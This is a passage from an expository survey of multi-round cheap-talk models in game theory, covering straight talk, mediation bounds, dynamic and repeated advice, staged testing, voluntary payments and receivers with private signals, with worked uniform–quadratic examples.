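
The reason is the same conflict between the two end groups that appeared in the two-round design. Let p be the chance that the receiver eventually learns which end the state is at. Low types will say "extreme" only if p is small enough, and high types only if it is large enough.

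Suppose that both end groups are tiny, that "middle" leads to the action 0.5, and that the receiver chooses 0.4 if she never learns which end the state is at. When b = 0.3, type 0 wants the action 0.3. He loses 0.04 by saying "middle". By saying "extreme", he loses 0.01 when she doesn't learn the truth and 0.09 when she does, so he is willing to say it if p, the chance that she learns the truth, is at most 0.375. Type 1 wants 1.3, and his corresponding losses are 0.64, 0.81 and 0.09, so he is willing to say "extreme" only if p is at least 0.236. Both types are therefore willing to say it when p is between 0.236 and 0.375.

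At b = 0.36, the same calculation shows that type 0 accepts p only up to 0.14, while type 1 needs at least 0.23, so no value of p satisfies both. Replacing 0.4 with another action doesn't help, and Chen and colleagues show that the two requirements conflict at every bias above 1/√8. A longer conversation can spread the lottery over many rounds, but the types still care about the overall chance that the receiver learns the truth. If her action varies more when she doesn't learn it, both types are worse off.

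### How much a further round adds

Between 1/8 and 1/√8, according to another theorem in the paper, the best straight talk with one more round is always strictly better than anything shorter. The improvement can be calculated for b = 1/4:

| | Cutoffs | Chance that the first lottery ends the talk | Receiver's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best two-round equilibrium | 0.081, 0.967 | 0.559 | 0.06971 |
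| A three-round equilibrium | 0.081, 0.967, 0.984 | 0.556 | 0.06969 |

The more detailed report itself adds almost nothing, because it only divides the top 3 per cent of states. Most of the gain comes from the first lottery. With two rounds, type 0.967 gets 0.984 if the talk goes on, but once the top group is divided, he gets 0.975. This makes "extreme" less attractive to him, so the first lottery has to end the talk slightly less often to keep him indifferent. When that lottery ends the talk, the receiver can't tell a state near 0 from one near 1, and her expected loss is large. The benefit of making this outcome slightly rarer outweighs the small added risk from the second lottery.

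Chen and colleagues calculate how much a conversation of unlimited length improves on the best non-monotonic equilibrium with two rounds. At every bias in the range, the gain is at most about 0.00003, less than 0.1 per cent of the receiver's loss. Much of the gain comes from the third round, and the value of each further round shrinks quickly. At b = 1/4, unlimited conversation closes less than 0.5 per cent of the gap between the two-round equilibrium and the best mediator.

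The theorem is also less secure than its statement suggests. Its proof starts from equilibria in which, after the first round, the types who leave early are all in the top group, and shows how to add a round that improves them. But it is only a conjecture in the paper that the best straight talk of every length has this form. If the conjecture is false, some other equilibrium might be the best at a given length, and the proof wouldn't show how to improve it. The paper has apparently not been published in a journal. *Gregory Pavlov*, the University of Western Ontario staff page for one of its four authors, still lists it as a working paper.

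### Closer interests don't call for longer talk

More than two rounds can help at intermediate biases but not at small ones, even though a smaller bias lets the sender distinguish more intervals in the one-message game. For biases up to 1/8, two rounds can match the best mediator, so further rounds cannot help. Between 1/8 and 1/√8, no finite number of rounds achieves everything that direct talk can. At 1/2 and above, any talk is useless.

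The difference comes from the lowest type. When the bias is at most 1/8, two rounds already give him exactly the action he wants. Above 1/8, each round of straight talk reduces his expected loss slightly but doesn't eliminate it.

Counting rounds could be misleading, since one round can carry many different messages. Chen and colleagues suggest instead counting the actions the receiver might take, which leads to a similar conclusion. The two-round equilibrium for b = 1/20 uses five actions, while at b = 1/4 every additional round of straight talk adds more, without limit. Closer interests still lead to better decisions for both parties, but the conversation that produces them can be shorter and simpler.

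### Choosing when to speak

When the talk can continue in only one way, the sender's strategy consists only of choosing when to leave it. Chen and colleagues use this to describe what happens as the number of rounds grows without limit. In their limiting game, time runs continuously from 0 to 1. The sender chooses when, if ever, to speak, and the talk may end at a random time before he does. The probabilities for that time are fixed in advance and don't depend on the state.

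If the sender speaks, the receiver chooses the average state of the types who speak at that moment. If the clock rings first, she chooses the average state of the types who have not yet spoken. In the equilibria that Chen and colleagues focus on, the lowest types never speak and the middle types all speak at time 0. Each higher type speaks at the time equal to his state, so a sender who speaks at 0.98 reveals that the state is exactly 0.98.

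The clock may ring right at the start, which corresponds to the first lottery. After that, it must ring at just the rate that makes each high type willing to speak when his turn comes. Suppose that it is type z's turn and that the receiver would choose y if the clock rang. By speaking now, he gets z, which is b below what he wants. If he waits until the action has risen by a small amount dz, his loss falls by 2b·dz. If the clock rings in the meantime, his loss rises from b² to (z + b − y)². The gain and the risk balance when the ringing rate is

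m(z) = 2b / [(z + b − y)² − b²].

This is a simplified form of the rate in the paper. When b = 1/4, the clock has about a 55 per cent chance of ringing at the start, but only between a 1 and 2 per cent chance of ringing during the high types' turns, because being mistaken for a possible low type would hurt them so much.

The best equilibrium of this kind changes smoothly with the bias. At b = 1/8 it is the same as the one-message equilibrium with a cutoff at 1/4, and there is no top group. As the bias grows, the bottom group shrinks, while a top group appears, grows, and then shrinks. Both groups vanish at b = 1/√8.

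Every equilibrium of this continuous-time form is the limit of straight-talk equilibria with more and more rounds. Chen and colleagues conjecture, but don't prove, that the best equilibria with finitely many rounds also approach the best continuous-time equilibrium. If so, a long but limited conversation can come arbitrarily close to what unlimited straight talk achieves. In Forges's job-market example, by contrast, some payoffs need a conversation with no deadline. Her conversation is certain to end eventually, though, while in the limit of straight talk, the conversation may go on through infinitely many rounds, because the top of the range can always be divided more finely. It is an open question whether games with finitely many states and actions ever need talk that might never end.

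The clock can also be interpreted without a lottery. In this version, the receiver acts at every instant on her current beliefs, without looking ahead, while the sender knows the state from the start and cares equally about all instants. The receiver's choices over time replace the random outcomes, so a 55 per cent chance of ending up with some action becomes 55 per cent of the time spent with it. Chen and colleagues point out that the sender's problem is the same in both cases.

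### Other conversations and the unresolved biases

Some informative conversations are not straight talk, including the earlier example for b = 0.2, with cutoffs at 0.02, 0.179 and 0.88. The lottery ends the talk with probability 0.09 after one of the sender's two first messages and 0.78 after the other. If the talk continues, he says which of his first message's two intervals contains the state. Since either first message can lead to more talk, there are two ways to continue instead of one. Chen and colleagues call this pattern overlapping and note that it exists only for biases below 1/4.

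Their other example, for b = 0.26, has a nested pattern. The sender first says which of three groups contains the state:

- The states from 0.13 to 0.90 form the middle group, and the talk ends at once.
- The states from 0.069 to 0.13 and from 0.90 to 0.97 form a second group. The lottery then ends the talk with probability 0.99.
- The states below 0.069 and above 0.97 form the outermost group, for which the probability is 0.59.

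If the talk goes on, the expert says which end of his group contains the state. Chen and colleagues state that, given the outermost group, it would be best for all the other types to send a single message that ends the talk. That would turn the nested pattern back into the non-monotonic equilibrium.

Neither example improves on straight talk, but they show that the class leaves out some equilibria. The conjecture that nothing beats the non-monotonic equilibrium covers only two rounds, and for longer conversations outside the class there is no comparable result at all. What researchers know therefore depends on the bias:

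| Bias | Best known conversation | What is unresolved |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1/8 | Two rounds at most, as good as the best mediator | Nothing |
| Between 1/8 and 1/√8 | Straight talk, slightly better with each round | Whether a different kind of conversation does better |
| Between 1/√8 and 1/2 | Babbling | Whether any conversation is informative |
| 1/2 or more | Babbling, as good as the best mediator | Nothing |

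The mediation bound implies that, at b = 1/4, a better conversation could reduce the receiver's loss by at most about a further 10 per cent. In the range where babbling is the only known equilibrium, the largest possible reduction is about 9 per cent just above b = 1/√8 and falls to zero at b = 1/2. Only a conversation without a deadline could possibly achieve these reductions.

In *Mediation is Cheap Talk*, Ivanov, Goltsman and Pavlov (2025) claim that cheap talk gives the same average payoffs as the best mediator if the distribution of states is sufficiently regular and the conflict of interest "exceeds any of a specified infinite set of thresholds". Taken literally, this would be hard to reconcile with the uniform–quadratic case, where the best mediator gives higher average payoffs than every finite conversation at all biases between 1/8 and 1/2. The claim makes more sense if it applies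 only when the bias equals one of the thresholds. These would then correspond to the isolated biases, such as 1/8 and 1/18, at which a single message already does as well as a mediator. On that reading, the paper extends a known result to other distributions, and the two unresolved ranges remain open.

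## Conversations in which the receiver also acts, tests, pays or has private information (since 2009)

In the conversations described so far, the receiver only takes part in a joint lottery and then makes one decision. Many decision-makers can also make decisions during the conversation, control what the expert learns, pay for advice, or use private information of their own. Each of these changes the expert's incentives even though the state stays the same, and some produce far larger gains than extra rounds of talk can.

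### Acting after every message

Golosov, Skreta and colleagues (2013), in *Dynamic Strategic Information Transmission*, let the receiver act after every message. The game lasts a fixed number of periods. In each one, the sender sends a message and the receiver chooses an action, and both players' losses add up over the periods. The receiver sees her own losses only at the end, since she could otherwise work out the state from them. The parties hold no joint lotteries. (Giving the sender a new state in every period creates a different problem.)

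Part of the gain arises because a sequence of actions can replace a lottery, as in the continuous-time version of straight talk. Two equally important periods work like a lottery with even odds. In an example with b = 1/12, the sender first says whether the state is below about 0.25. If it is, the receiver chooses 0.125 in both periods. If it isn't, she chooses about 0.625 in the first period. The sender then says whether the state is below about 0.46, and in the second period the receiver chooses 0.35 if it is and 0.73 if it isn't. Her total loss is about 0.052, compared with 0.056 if she acts twice on the best single message. The example is equivalent to Krishna and Morgan's follow-up question with a stopping probability of one-half.

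Their other design, in which the sender separates the middle of the range from the two ends, also carries over. Golosov and colleagues find that with two equal periods it works up to b = 0.256, where the receiver loses 0.144 in total, compared with 0.167 without communication. The limit is lower than in a conversation with a lottery because equal periods fix the chance of stopping at one-half, and larger biases need a higher chance.

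The main result is that, with enough periods and a small enough bias, the sender can reveal the exact state and the receiver can use it for the rest of the game. In the uniform–quadratic case, no conversation before a single decision can reveal the exact state if the bias is positive.

### Why distant types have to pool

Full revelation is impossible if the types who share a message always form an interval. It would require a last period in which some interval of types splits into exact states. The receiver's action would not change after that, so the sender would face the same choice as in the one-message game and would exaggerate slightly, which an interval always leaves him room to do. Golosov and colleagues note that infinitely many periods wouldn't help, and that when b is too large for a single message to be informative, equilibria built from intervals convey nothing in the longer game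 either.

If the receiver knows that the state is one of a few values, each more than 2b from the next, the sender tells the truth because even the smallest exaggeration would overshoot by too much. The same reasoning applies in Wolitzky's four-state example with a small bias. Golosov and colleagues call such a set of values a separable group. The idea is for the sender to reveal first which group contains the state and later the state itself.

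Their simplest example has two periods, a uniform state and a sender who cares only about the current period. The sender's first message names one of these groups:

- For each x between 1/8 and 3/8, the states x and 1 − x form a pair.
- For each x between 0 and 1/8, the states x, 1/2 − x, 5/8 − x and 7/8 + x form a group of four.

Every state belongs to a group whose average is 1/2, so the receiver chooses 1/2 in the first period whatever the sender says. The sender cares only about that action, so he has no reason to name the wrong group. In the second period he reveals the state. The closest members of any group, 1/2 − x and 5/8 − x, are 1/8 apart, so he tells the truth as long as 2b is below 1/8, which means b is below 1/16.

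Suppose b = 0.05 and the state is 0.4. The sender names the group 0.1, 0.4, 0.525 and 0.975, and the receiver chooses 0.5. In the second period the sender wants the action 0.45. He misses it by 0.05 if he tells the truth and by 0.075 if he claims 0.525, and the other two claims are much worse.

The groups of four are necessary because of the states near the middle. If the sender paired every state with its mirror image, 0.49 would share a message with 0.51, and those two states are too close together to separate.

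Full revelation can leave the receiver worse off than a single message would. In the first period she acts as if she had heard nothing, so her loss is 1/12, or 0.083. At b = 0.05, her loss with the best single message is only 0.016 per period. Using that message's information in every period is therefore better for her than full revelation unless she has at least six decisions to make.

### A patient sender and the threat of silence

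A sender who cares about the future would exploit this scheme. With b = 0.05, type 0.4 could name the group 0.05, 0.45, 0.575 and 0.925. The first action would still be 0.5, and in the second period he could claim to be type 0.45 and get his ideal action, 0.45. Preventing this requires early actions that compensate him for telling the truth later.

That would be easy if the receiver followed every recommendation. The sender could recommend θ + 2b in the first of two periods and θ in the second. If he pretended that the state was higher by d, his total loss would be

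(b + d)² + (b − d)² = 2b² + 2d²,

so he would do best with d = 0. The trouble is that the recommendation θ + 2b gives the state away. The receiver, with nothing left to learn, would choose θ at once, and the sender would lose his compensation.

Pairing distant types also solves this problem. If two types make the same early recommendation, the receiver doesn't yet know which one she is facing, and she wants to find out. The sender tells her only if she has followed his earlier advice. Otherwise, he babbles for the rest of the game.

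A simplified case shows when this threat works. Suppose that two equally likely partners are a distance d apart and recommend the action u for n periods, after which the sender reveals the state for the remaining m periods. If the receiver obeys, her loss in each early period is d²/4 plus the squared distance between u and the partners' midpoint, and her later losses are zero. If she disobeys, she chooses the midpoint and loses d²/4 in every period. She obeys if

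n(u − midpoint)² ≤ m·d²/4.

When n and m are equal, this means that u has to lie between the two partners' states.

The early action must also give the sender the right incentives. A small exaggeration brings the later actions closer to what he wants, so it must make the early ones worse by the same amount. With a single early action u(θ), this requires

n·u′(θ)·(u(θ) − θ − b) = m·b,

where u′(θ) is the rate at which the recommendation changes with the state. The condition has to hold for both partners, although they share the recommendation. Other conditions stop a sender from imitating more distant types. Golosov and colleagues find that meeting all of them takes at least two different early actions and at least four intervals of types. Types in the lowest interval pair with types in the third, and types in the second pair with types in the fourth. As many as four types may share the first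 recommendation, and they divide into pairs before the final revelation.

The early advice can be very poor. In Golosov and colleagues' four-period example, with b of about 1/61, the early recommendations lie between roughly 0.8 and 1.1 in every state, even those near 0. They suspect that no version of the scheme would let the receiver take her best action in the early periods, which is why they need the threat.

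With quadratic losses and players who don't discount the future, the theorem guarantees full revelation for every b up to 1/61, provided the game is long enough and the distribution of the state is suitable. Many distributions qualify, but the theorem doesn't establish that the uniform distribution is one of them. The restrictions on b and on the distribution both come from the receiver's incentives, since the sender's conditions hold for any b below 1/16. If the receiver cared only about the final decision, she would lose nothing by taking the early actions, and the scheme would work for all such b and any distribution.

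When the players are equally patient, the early losses don't become negligible in a long game, even though the sender reveals the state by the fifth period at the latest. As m grows, the sender has more to gain from exaggerating, and by the equation above, the early distortions must be larger. More generally, an arbitrator with binding authority could pick one period at random and impose the action the receiver would have taken in it. The sender would face the same incentives as in the long game, so the receiver's average loss per period can't be lower than under the best arbitrator.

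This argument fails if the sender cares less about the future than the receiver does. Early favours are then worth more to him than later exaggeration, and small distortions are enough. Golosov and colleagues prove that full revelation is possible for any b below 1/16 and almost any distribution if the sender is impatient, the receiver is sufficiently patient and the game is long enough. The receiver's average loss then approaches zero. They suggest this may be a reason to hire consultants for short periods instead of keeping permanent advisers.

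The threat of silence faces the same objection as the lotteries, because after the receiver has disobeyed, she would still want to know the state and the sender would still be willing to reveal it. Golosov and colleagues say that their equilibria are complex and don't claim that anyone communicates this way. They wanted to find out whether full revelation is possible at all.

### Testing what the expert doesn't yet know

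A sender who already knows the state can tailor his lie to it. In *Dynamic Information Revelation in Cheap Talk*, Ivanov (2015) studies a sender who starts out knowing as little about the state as the receiver does. The receiver chooses a series of tests. The sender privately sees each result and sends a cheap-talk message about it, and the receiver makes one decision at the end. Fischer and Stocken (2001) had shown that a receiver can gain by limiting what the sender knows. Ivanov finds that she can gain much more by letting him learn in stages.

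Each test tells the sender whether the state is above some cutoff, and the cutoffs fall from one test to the next. His example has b = 3/14, or about 0.214, with cutoffs at 6/7 and 3/7:

1. The sender learns whether the state is above 6/7. If he says it is, the receiver chooses 13/14, whatever he says later.
2. Otherwise he learns whether the state is above 3/7. The receiver chooses 9/14 if he says it is and 3/14 if he says it isn't.

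If the state is above 6/7, the sender reports the result truthfully, because he would like an action higher than 13/14, the highest one available.

If the expert learns that the state is below 6/7, its average is 3/7 and he would like the action 9/14. If he claims "above", the receiver chooses 13/14, and the expert's expected loss is 1/7 (about 0.143). If he says "below", he learns more from the next test and the receiver's action reflects it, so his expected loss is only 3/49 (about 0.061). By lying, he would lose the benefit of that later information.

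In the second test, a sender who learns that the state is above 3/7 can choose between the actions 9/14 and 3/14, and he prefers the higher one. If the state is below 3/7, it averages 3/14 and he wants 6/14, which is halfway between the two actions, so he is indifferent and willing to tell the truth.

The falling order is essential. The sender gets precise information only after the state turns out to be above a cutoff, and then no higher action is available. When higher actions are available, he knows only that the state is below the cutoff. If the cutoffs rose instead, he would get precise information after the state turned out to be below one of them, and he could still exaggerate by claiming that it was above.

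The gain is large compared with anything a fully informed sender could offer:

| Arrangement at b = 3/14 | Receiver's expected loss |
|---|---|
| Fully informed sender, one message | 0.0668 |
| Fully informed sender, best mediator | 0.0561 |
| One test, with a cutoff at 1/2 | 0.0208 |
| Two tests, with cutoffs at 6/7 and 3/7 | 0.0134 |
| Unlimited number of tests | 0.0131 |

In the uniform–quadratic case, the receiver can learn any state above 4b as precisely as she likes by using enough closely spaced cutoffs. At 4b the method reaches its limit. A sender who knows only that the state is below 4b wants the action 3b on average. Saying "above" gives him about 4b and saying "below" gives him 2b, so he is just willing to tell the truth. One more test at 2b is still possible, which leaves two intervals of length 2b and a loss of

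2 × (2b)³/12 = 4b³/3.

With a single stage, meaning one test followed by one report, the best loss is about b²/3 when b is small. The ratio of the two losses is 1/(4b), which is 2.5 at b = 0.1 and 25 at b = 0.01, and grows without bound as b approaches zero. The absolute difference between them shrinks, because both losses approach zero.

Reaching these figures can take many tests. At b = 0.1, a single test that shows the sender which fifth of the range contains the state reduces the receiver's loss to 0.0033. The receiver needs five yes-or-no tests to improve on that, and with unlimited tests her loss falls to 0.0013. Ivanov points out that if every test has a fixed cost, a single test with several cutoffs may be better.

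The receiver doesn't have to commit to the series in advance, because if she departs from it, the sender babbles from then on and she gains nothing. But she does need to control what the sender learns. At b = 3/14, a sender who already knew that the state was 0.8 would want an action of about 1.01, so he would falsely say "above 6/7" and get 0.93. Ivanov claims that the scheme survives if the sender privately knows whether the state is above or below some level, but this can't be true of every level. If he knew from the start that the state was above 3/7 and then learned that it was below 6/7, he would want the action 12/14. He would lie, because lying would give him 13/14, which is closer to 12/14 than the 9/14 he would get by telling the truth.

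Ivanov suggests weapons testing as an application. The US Congress sets a weapon's budget, while the military evaluates the weapon and tends to favour higher spending. To learn the highest temperature at which the weapon works, Congress could require field tests at successively lower temperatures, with a report after each one. This assumes that the military can't learn that temperature any other way.

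Ivanov showed in 2013 that the receiver can learn the state exactly if later tests may depend on earlier reports. Golosov and colleagues describe this design as another use of separable groups. A device first tells the sender only which group contains the state, and it reveals the state only if he reports the group truthfully. The receiver does not have to follow advice that lowers their payoff, and a sender who lies loses the chance to learn the state. However, the tests must depend on the sender's earlier reports, whereas in the 2015 scheme the receiver can fix the whole series at the start.

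### Paying after each message

In *Multistage information transmission with voluntary monetary transfers* (Sadakane, 2023), the sender is again fully informed, and the receiver can pay him any amount after each message. She makes a single decision after the last period. Her loss is the usual squared distance between the decision and her ideal one, plus whatever she pays. The sender's loss is s times the squared distance between the decision and his own ideal, minus what he receives, so a small s means he cares mainly about money.

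Paying the sender more for reports of low states would offset his temptation to exaggerate. But no contract binds the receiver to pay, and once she has heard a message she has no reason to. If the sender sends several messages, she can instead pay to hear the next one.

In Sadakane's example, b = 1/12 and s = 0.06. The sender first says whether the state is above 5/6. If it is, the receiver chooses 11/12 and pays nothing. If it isn't, she pays 0.0084; if she doesn't pay, he babbles. Once she has paid, he says whether the state is below or above 1/4, and she chooses 1/8 or 13/24 respectively.

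The payment is just large enough to make type 5/6 honest. He wants 11/12 and gets it by saying "above". If he said "below", he would get 13/24, which is 0.375 too low. With s = 0.06, that would lower his payoff by 0.06 × 0.375² = 0.0084, exactly what the receiver would pay him. Type 1/4 wants 1/3, halfway between 1/8 and 13/24, so the second report is credible without further payment. This report reduces the receiver's expected loss by 0.036, more than four times what she pays for it.

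| At b = 1/12 | Expected loss from the decision | Expected payment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One message | 0.02778 | 0 | 0.02778 |
| Best mediator | 0.02546 | 0 | 0.02546 |
| Two messages with a payment between them | 0.01823 | 0.00703 | 0.02526 |

Sadakane calls the information that the sender still holds back a hostage. The receiver makes her last payment only because some information will follow it. That information must be credible without money, which requires an informative one-message equilibrium among the remaining types. In the uniform–quadratic case, this is possible only if b is below 1/4. At larger biases there is no hostage, so she never pays and learns nothing. (The parties can't hold joint lotteries in this model.)

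The sender's need to withhold some information until he is paid also rules out full revelation. If he revealed every state exactly, he would gain 2sb for each unit of exaggeration, so the total he is paid would have to fall by 2sb for each unit increase in the reported state. Every state would then have a different total, so by the time the receiver owed the last instalment for a low state, she would already know the state and would not pay. Sadakane proves that every equilibrium divides the range of states into a finite number of intervals.

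The hostage limits what the receiver can achieve. The information that follows the largest total payment must distinguish at least two intervals, and the higher one must be at least 4b longer than the lower. So at least one interval is longer than 4b, and the receiver's loss always exceeds (4b)³/12, or 16b³/3. She can get close to this limit if the sender cares mostly about money and the conversation is long.

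In the long conversations that Sadakane constructs, the sender first says whether the state is in one of a few wide intervals at the top. The receiver pays nothing for this. If the state is lower, he rules out one narrow interval after another from the top down, and she makes a small payment each time. The lowest states are also grouped into wide intervals, and he waits until the end to reveal which of these contains the state, so that she has a reason to keep paying. Information about the high states stays coarse because paying for precision there would raise the payments needed for all lower states.

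A receiver who could sign a binding contract wouldn't need the hostage. Krishna and Morgan showed in 2008 that she could then buy full revelation but would do better to buy exact information only about low states. Sadakane's scheme is therefore worse for her than the best contract. But for any s, it gives her a lower total loss than the best mediator does if b is small enough.

When b is close to 1/4, the receiver has to care much more about the decision than the sender does. For biases between 1/12 and 1/4, a single message distinguishes at most two intervals. An earlier version of Sadakane's paper shows that one payment allows three if s is below

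(1 − 4b)/(1 + 12b).

At b = 0.2 this limit is 1/17, so the decision has to matter at least 17 times as much to the receiver as to the sender, relative to money.

Sadakane applies the model to police informants, who often have no written agreement about their pay, and cites evidence that US drug agents have broken oral promises to them. An informant who tells everything at once depends on such a promise to get paid. If he releases the information in stages, the police have a reason to pay him before they hear the rest.

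### A receiver with a signal of her own

Decision-makers often know something about the matter before they ask. It might seem that the receiver could get a better answer by first telling the expert what she knows. Chen (2009), in *Communication with Two-sided Asymmetric Information*, finds that she often can't do this credibly. (This is Ying Chen, who devised the selection test with Kartik and Sobel. Yi Chen co-wrote the paper on straight talk.)

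In Chen's model, the receiver has a private signal that is either low or high, and a high signal is more likely when the state is high. The sender knows the state but not the signal. In her example the state is uniform, b is 0.15, and the chance of a low signal falls steadily from 3/4 at state 0 to 1/4 at state 1.

Suppose the receiver announces her signal, the sender believes her, and he sends the most informative message he can. After a high signal she thinks high states are more likely, so she responds to any message with a higher action. This brings her action closer to the one the sender wants and allows a more balanced division of the range. The cutoff is 0.25 if the sender believes the signal is high, but only 0.13 if he believes it is low.

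| Receiver's actual signal | Her loss if the sender believes it is low | Her loss if he believes it is high |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.048 | 0.031 |
| High | 0.055 | 0.039 |

The receiver wants the sender to believe that her signal is high, whether or not it is. She would therefore lie if it were low, so the sender has no reason to believe her announcement. Chen proves that this happens whenever the cutoffs for a high signal aren't too far to the right, so that a receiver with a low signal still prefers the lower of the two neighbouring actions at each cutoff. In the example, a receiver with a low signal would choose 0.12 or 0.57, and the cutoff of 0.25 is much closer to 0.12.

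The receiver loses little by being unable to speak credibly in this example. If she could prove her signal and always did so, her average loss would be 0.0432. If she keeps it private, the sender uses a cutoff of 0.183 and her loss is 0.0434. Chen notes that a receiver who could prove her signal wouldn't necessarily always reveal it, because she may sometimes prefer to keep the sender uncertain, whichever signal she has.

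Having a signal can even hurt the receiver. With no signal, she would face a cutoff of 0.2 and lose slightly less than if she had a signal and kept it private. The difference here is under 0.1 per cent, but it means that free information has no value to her if the sender knows she has it. Gathering it secretly would help her, because the sender would then keep his cutoff at 0.2.

When the receiver keeps her signal private, the sender can't be sure how she will respond to a message. As with a joint lottery, this uncertainty can support an equilibrium in which he separates the middle of the range from the ends. He says "extreme" if the state is below 0.109 or above 0.905, and the receiver then chooses 0.28 if her signal is low and 0.68 if it is high. If he says "moderate", she chooses 0.45 or 0.56. A sender at either end is willing to say "extreme" because he expects her signal to lead her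 to the closer action, while a sender in the middle prefers the safer pair of actions. This equilibrium barely helps the receiver, whose loss is 0.073, compared with 0.076 if she relied on her signal alone.

The same difficulty arises if the receiver's private information is about her own preferences. Chen notes that a sender reveals more to someone whose interests seem close to his, so a receiver who disagrees with him strongly would claim to disagree only slightly. This is an argument for letting subordinates report before managers share their own views.

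Speaking first sometimes helps the receiver. Chen mentions an example, under restrictive conditions, in which the receiver does better by partly revealing her signal than by keeping it private. She also cites earlier work by Joel Watson, who found conditions for full revelation when the two parties' information is complementary. In Tucker-Foltz and Zeckhauser's example with six goods, the seller could speak first credibly because the question she needed answered depended on her good. In Chen's example where the receiver cannot speak credibly, the same answer from the sender is most useful to her whichever signal she has, so she always makes the claim that produces it.

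## Repeated advice on new questions (2013–2026)

Many experts advise the same person for years, on a different question each time. A civil servant briefs a minister on one policy after another, and a financial adviser recommends a series of investments. In models of these relationships, a new state is drawn at random in each period, the sender reports on it and the receiver acts. The receiver can let the sender's report today affect how she treats his later reports, which lets her discipline him in a way she can't when there is only one decision.

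How well this works depends on what the parties learn about the past and how patient they are. The receiver may later find out whether each report was true, or she may see only the reports. The sender may or may not see what she did with his advice. Economists measure patience with a discount factor, δ. A payoff one period from now counts δ times as much as the same payoff today, so a patient player has a δ close to 1.

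### When lies come to light

If the receiver always learns the state after she acts, she can believe the sender until she catches him in a lie and then ignore him forever. In *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk*, Kivinen and Kuzmics (2026) connect this strategy with the proverb "Fool me once, shame on you."

In the uniform–quadratic case, an honest sender whom the receiver believes loses b² in every period, because her action always falls short of the one he wants by b. If she ignores him, he loses b² + 1/12. A lie saves him at most b² once and then costs him 1/12 in every later period, so he has no reason to lie if

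b² ≤ δ / (12(1 − δ)).

At b = 0.3, this holds whenever δ is at least 0.52. The receiver then loses nothing in any period, whereas no conversation before a single decision could bring her loss below 0.070. The result also holds for larger biases, but it requires more patience (a higher δ).

This is an instance of the folk theorem for repeated games. Under that theorem, players who are patient enough and can see what happened in the past can sustain almost any feasible payoffs that leave each of them better off than the worst payoff the other could force on them.

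### A quota on reports

Decision makers often never learn whether the advice they received was true. A funding agency, for example, may never find out whether a project it rejected would have succeeded. But if it knows that half of all projects are good, and an adviser praises nine out of ten, it knows that he is exaggerating even if it can't tell which reports are false.

In *Dynamic Sender-Receiver Games*, Renault, Solan and Vieille (2012) show how a receiver can use such knowledge. In a version of their example, the state is equally likely to be low or high in each period, independently of the past. Each cell gives the sender's payoff, then the receiver's.

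| | Low action | High action |
|---|---|---|
| Low state | 1.5, 1 | 2, 0 |
| High state | 1, 0 | 2, 2 |

The sender always wants the high action, so if the parties met only once, talk would convey nothing. The receiver would always take the high action, which gives her 1 on average and him 2.

Suppose they meet repeatedly, and the receiver divides time into blocks of 100 periods. In each block the sender may say "high" 50 times and "low" 50 times. She does what he says until he has used up one of the two reports, and then takes the other action for the rest of the block. If he says "high" when the state is low, he gains 0.5, but he has one fewer "high" report for a high state, where it is worth 1. So it is best for him to save his "high" reports for high states. Honest reporting gives him about 1.75 per period and her about 1.5.

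The states won't split exactly evenly, so even an honest sender will usually run out of one report early. On average, this fixes the receiver's action for the last 8 periods in a block of 100, and for the last 25 in a block of 1,000. Longer blocks therefore waste a smaller share of the periods. The players also have to be patient, because an impatient sender would rather have the high actions early in the block. Renault and colleagues claim only that any best reply to the quota is truthful in most periods.

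A two-period block, the shortest possible, shows how much patience is needed. In the first period the sender reports and the receiver follows his report. In the second she takes the other action. If he falsely says "high", he gains 0.5 now, but in the next period he gets the low action, worth 1.25 on average, instead of the high action, worth 2. He loses by lying if the discount factor δ is above 2/3, because 0.75δ is then more than 0.5. The receiver averages at least 1.125, already more than she gets without communication.

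The receiver must also follow the quota. When it calls for the low action and she knows nothing about the state, she would rather take the high one. If she does, the sender sees it and babbles from then on, which lowers her payoff by about 0.5 per period. The sender prefers this outcome, since he gets 2 when she ignores him and only 1.75 when he is honest. Babbling can therefore punish the receiver in this example but not the sender, and only the quota keeps him honest.

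The general theorem covers any finite number of states. The state may depend on its previous value, as long as this influence fades over time. Both parties see the receiver's actions, but she never learns past states or her own past payoffs. Since she can check only frequencies, the sender could report invented states instead of the real ones, provided that he names each state as often as it really occurs. Honest reporting has to be at least as good for him as any such invention. With two states, this requires that

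u(high state, high action) + u(low state, low action) ≥ u(high state, low action) + u(low state, high action),

where u is the sender's payoff. In the example, the left side is 3.5 and the right side is 3. If the receiver also gets at least her babbling payoff, sufficiently patient players can come as close as they like to the honest outcome. (The theorem also needs at least one outcome that meets both conditions strictly, and a public random draw in every period, which simultaneous messages can replace.)

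Under a further condition on how the state changes, Renault and colleagues show that patient players can't reach any other payoffs. The limit then depends only on how often each state occurs, not on how one period's state is related to the next or whether the sender knows future states.

A quota can even remove the effect of the bias in the quadratic case. Suppose b = 0.3, the true states in two periods are 0.2 and 0.6, and the sender must report each number once. If he is honest, each action is 0.3 below the one he wants, for a total loss of 0.18. If he swaps the reports, he gets 0.6 when he wants 0.5 and 0.2 when he wants 0.9, for a total loss of 0.50. In general, swapping the reports for two states a distance d apart raises his total loss by 2d², whatever the bias. He would like every action to be higher, but the quota fixes how often the receiver takes each one, so he can only choose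 when. Honest reporting therefore meets the theorem's condition on any grid of equally likely states, and with a fine grid the receiver's loss can be close to zero at any bias.

Meng (2021), in *On the value of repetition for communication games*, allows general states, actions and preferences. The state is drawn independently in each period, and there are public random signals. Meng characterizes the payoffs that the parties can reach as they become very patient, and studies how quickly they approach those payoffs as their patience increases. Kivinen and Kuzmics describe the result as a folk theorem.

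### Senders who want the same action in every state

If the sender's payoff doesn't depend on the state, the two sides of the quota condition are equal, so even a perfectly patient sender has no reason to prefer the truth. An impatient sender has a reason to lie, since given 50 "high" reports, he would use them all in the first 50 periods. In *Dynamic Communication with Biased Senders* (2017), Margaria and Smolin point out this weakness and propose a different method for such senders.

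The method relies on the sender's payoff depending only on the receiver's action. The receiver therefore always knows the sender's payoff so far and can make sure that his total is the same whatever he says.

For example, suppose that the sender gets 1 from the high action and 0 from the low one, and that δ is 0.9. The two states are equally likely, and the receiver gets 1 if her action matches the state and 0 otherwise. In the first of every three periods, the sender reports and she follows his report. In the other two she ignores him:

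- If he said "high", she takes the low action both times.
- If he said "low", she takes the high action in the second period and, with probability of about 0.12, in the third as well.

Saying "high" gives him 1 immediately. Saying "low" gives him 0.9 from the second period and 0.12 × 0.81, or about 0.1, from the third, which also comes to 1. Because the payoffs are equal, he is willing to tell the truth. The receiver makes the right decision every time in the first period and half the time in the others. Without communication, she would be right half the time in every period.

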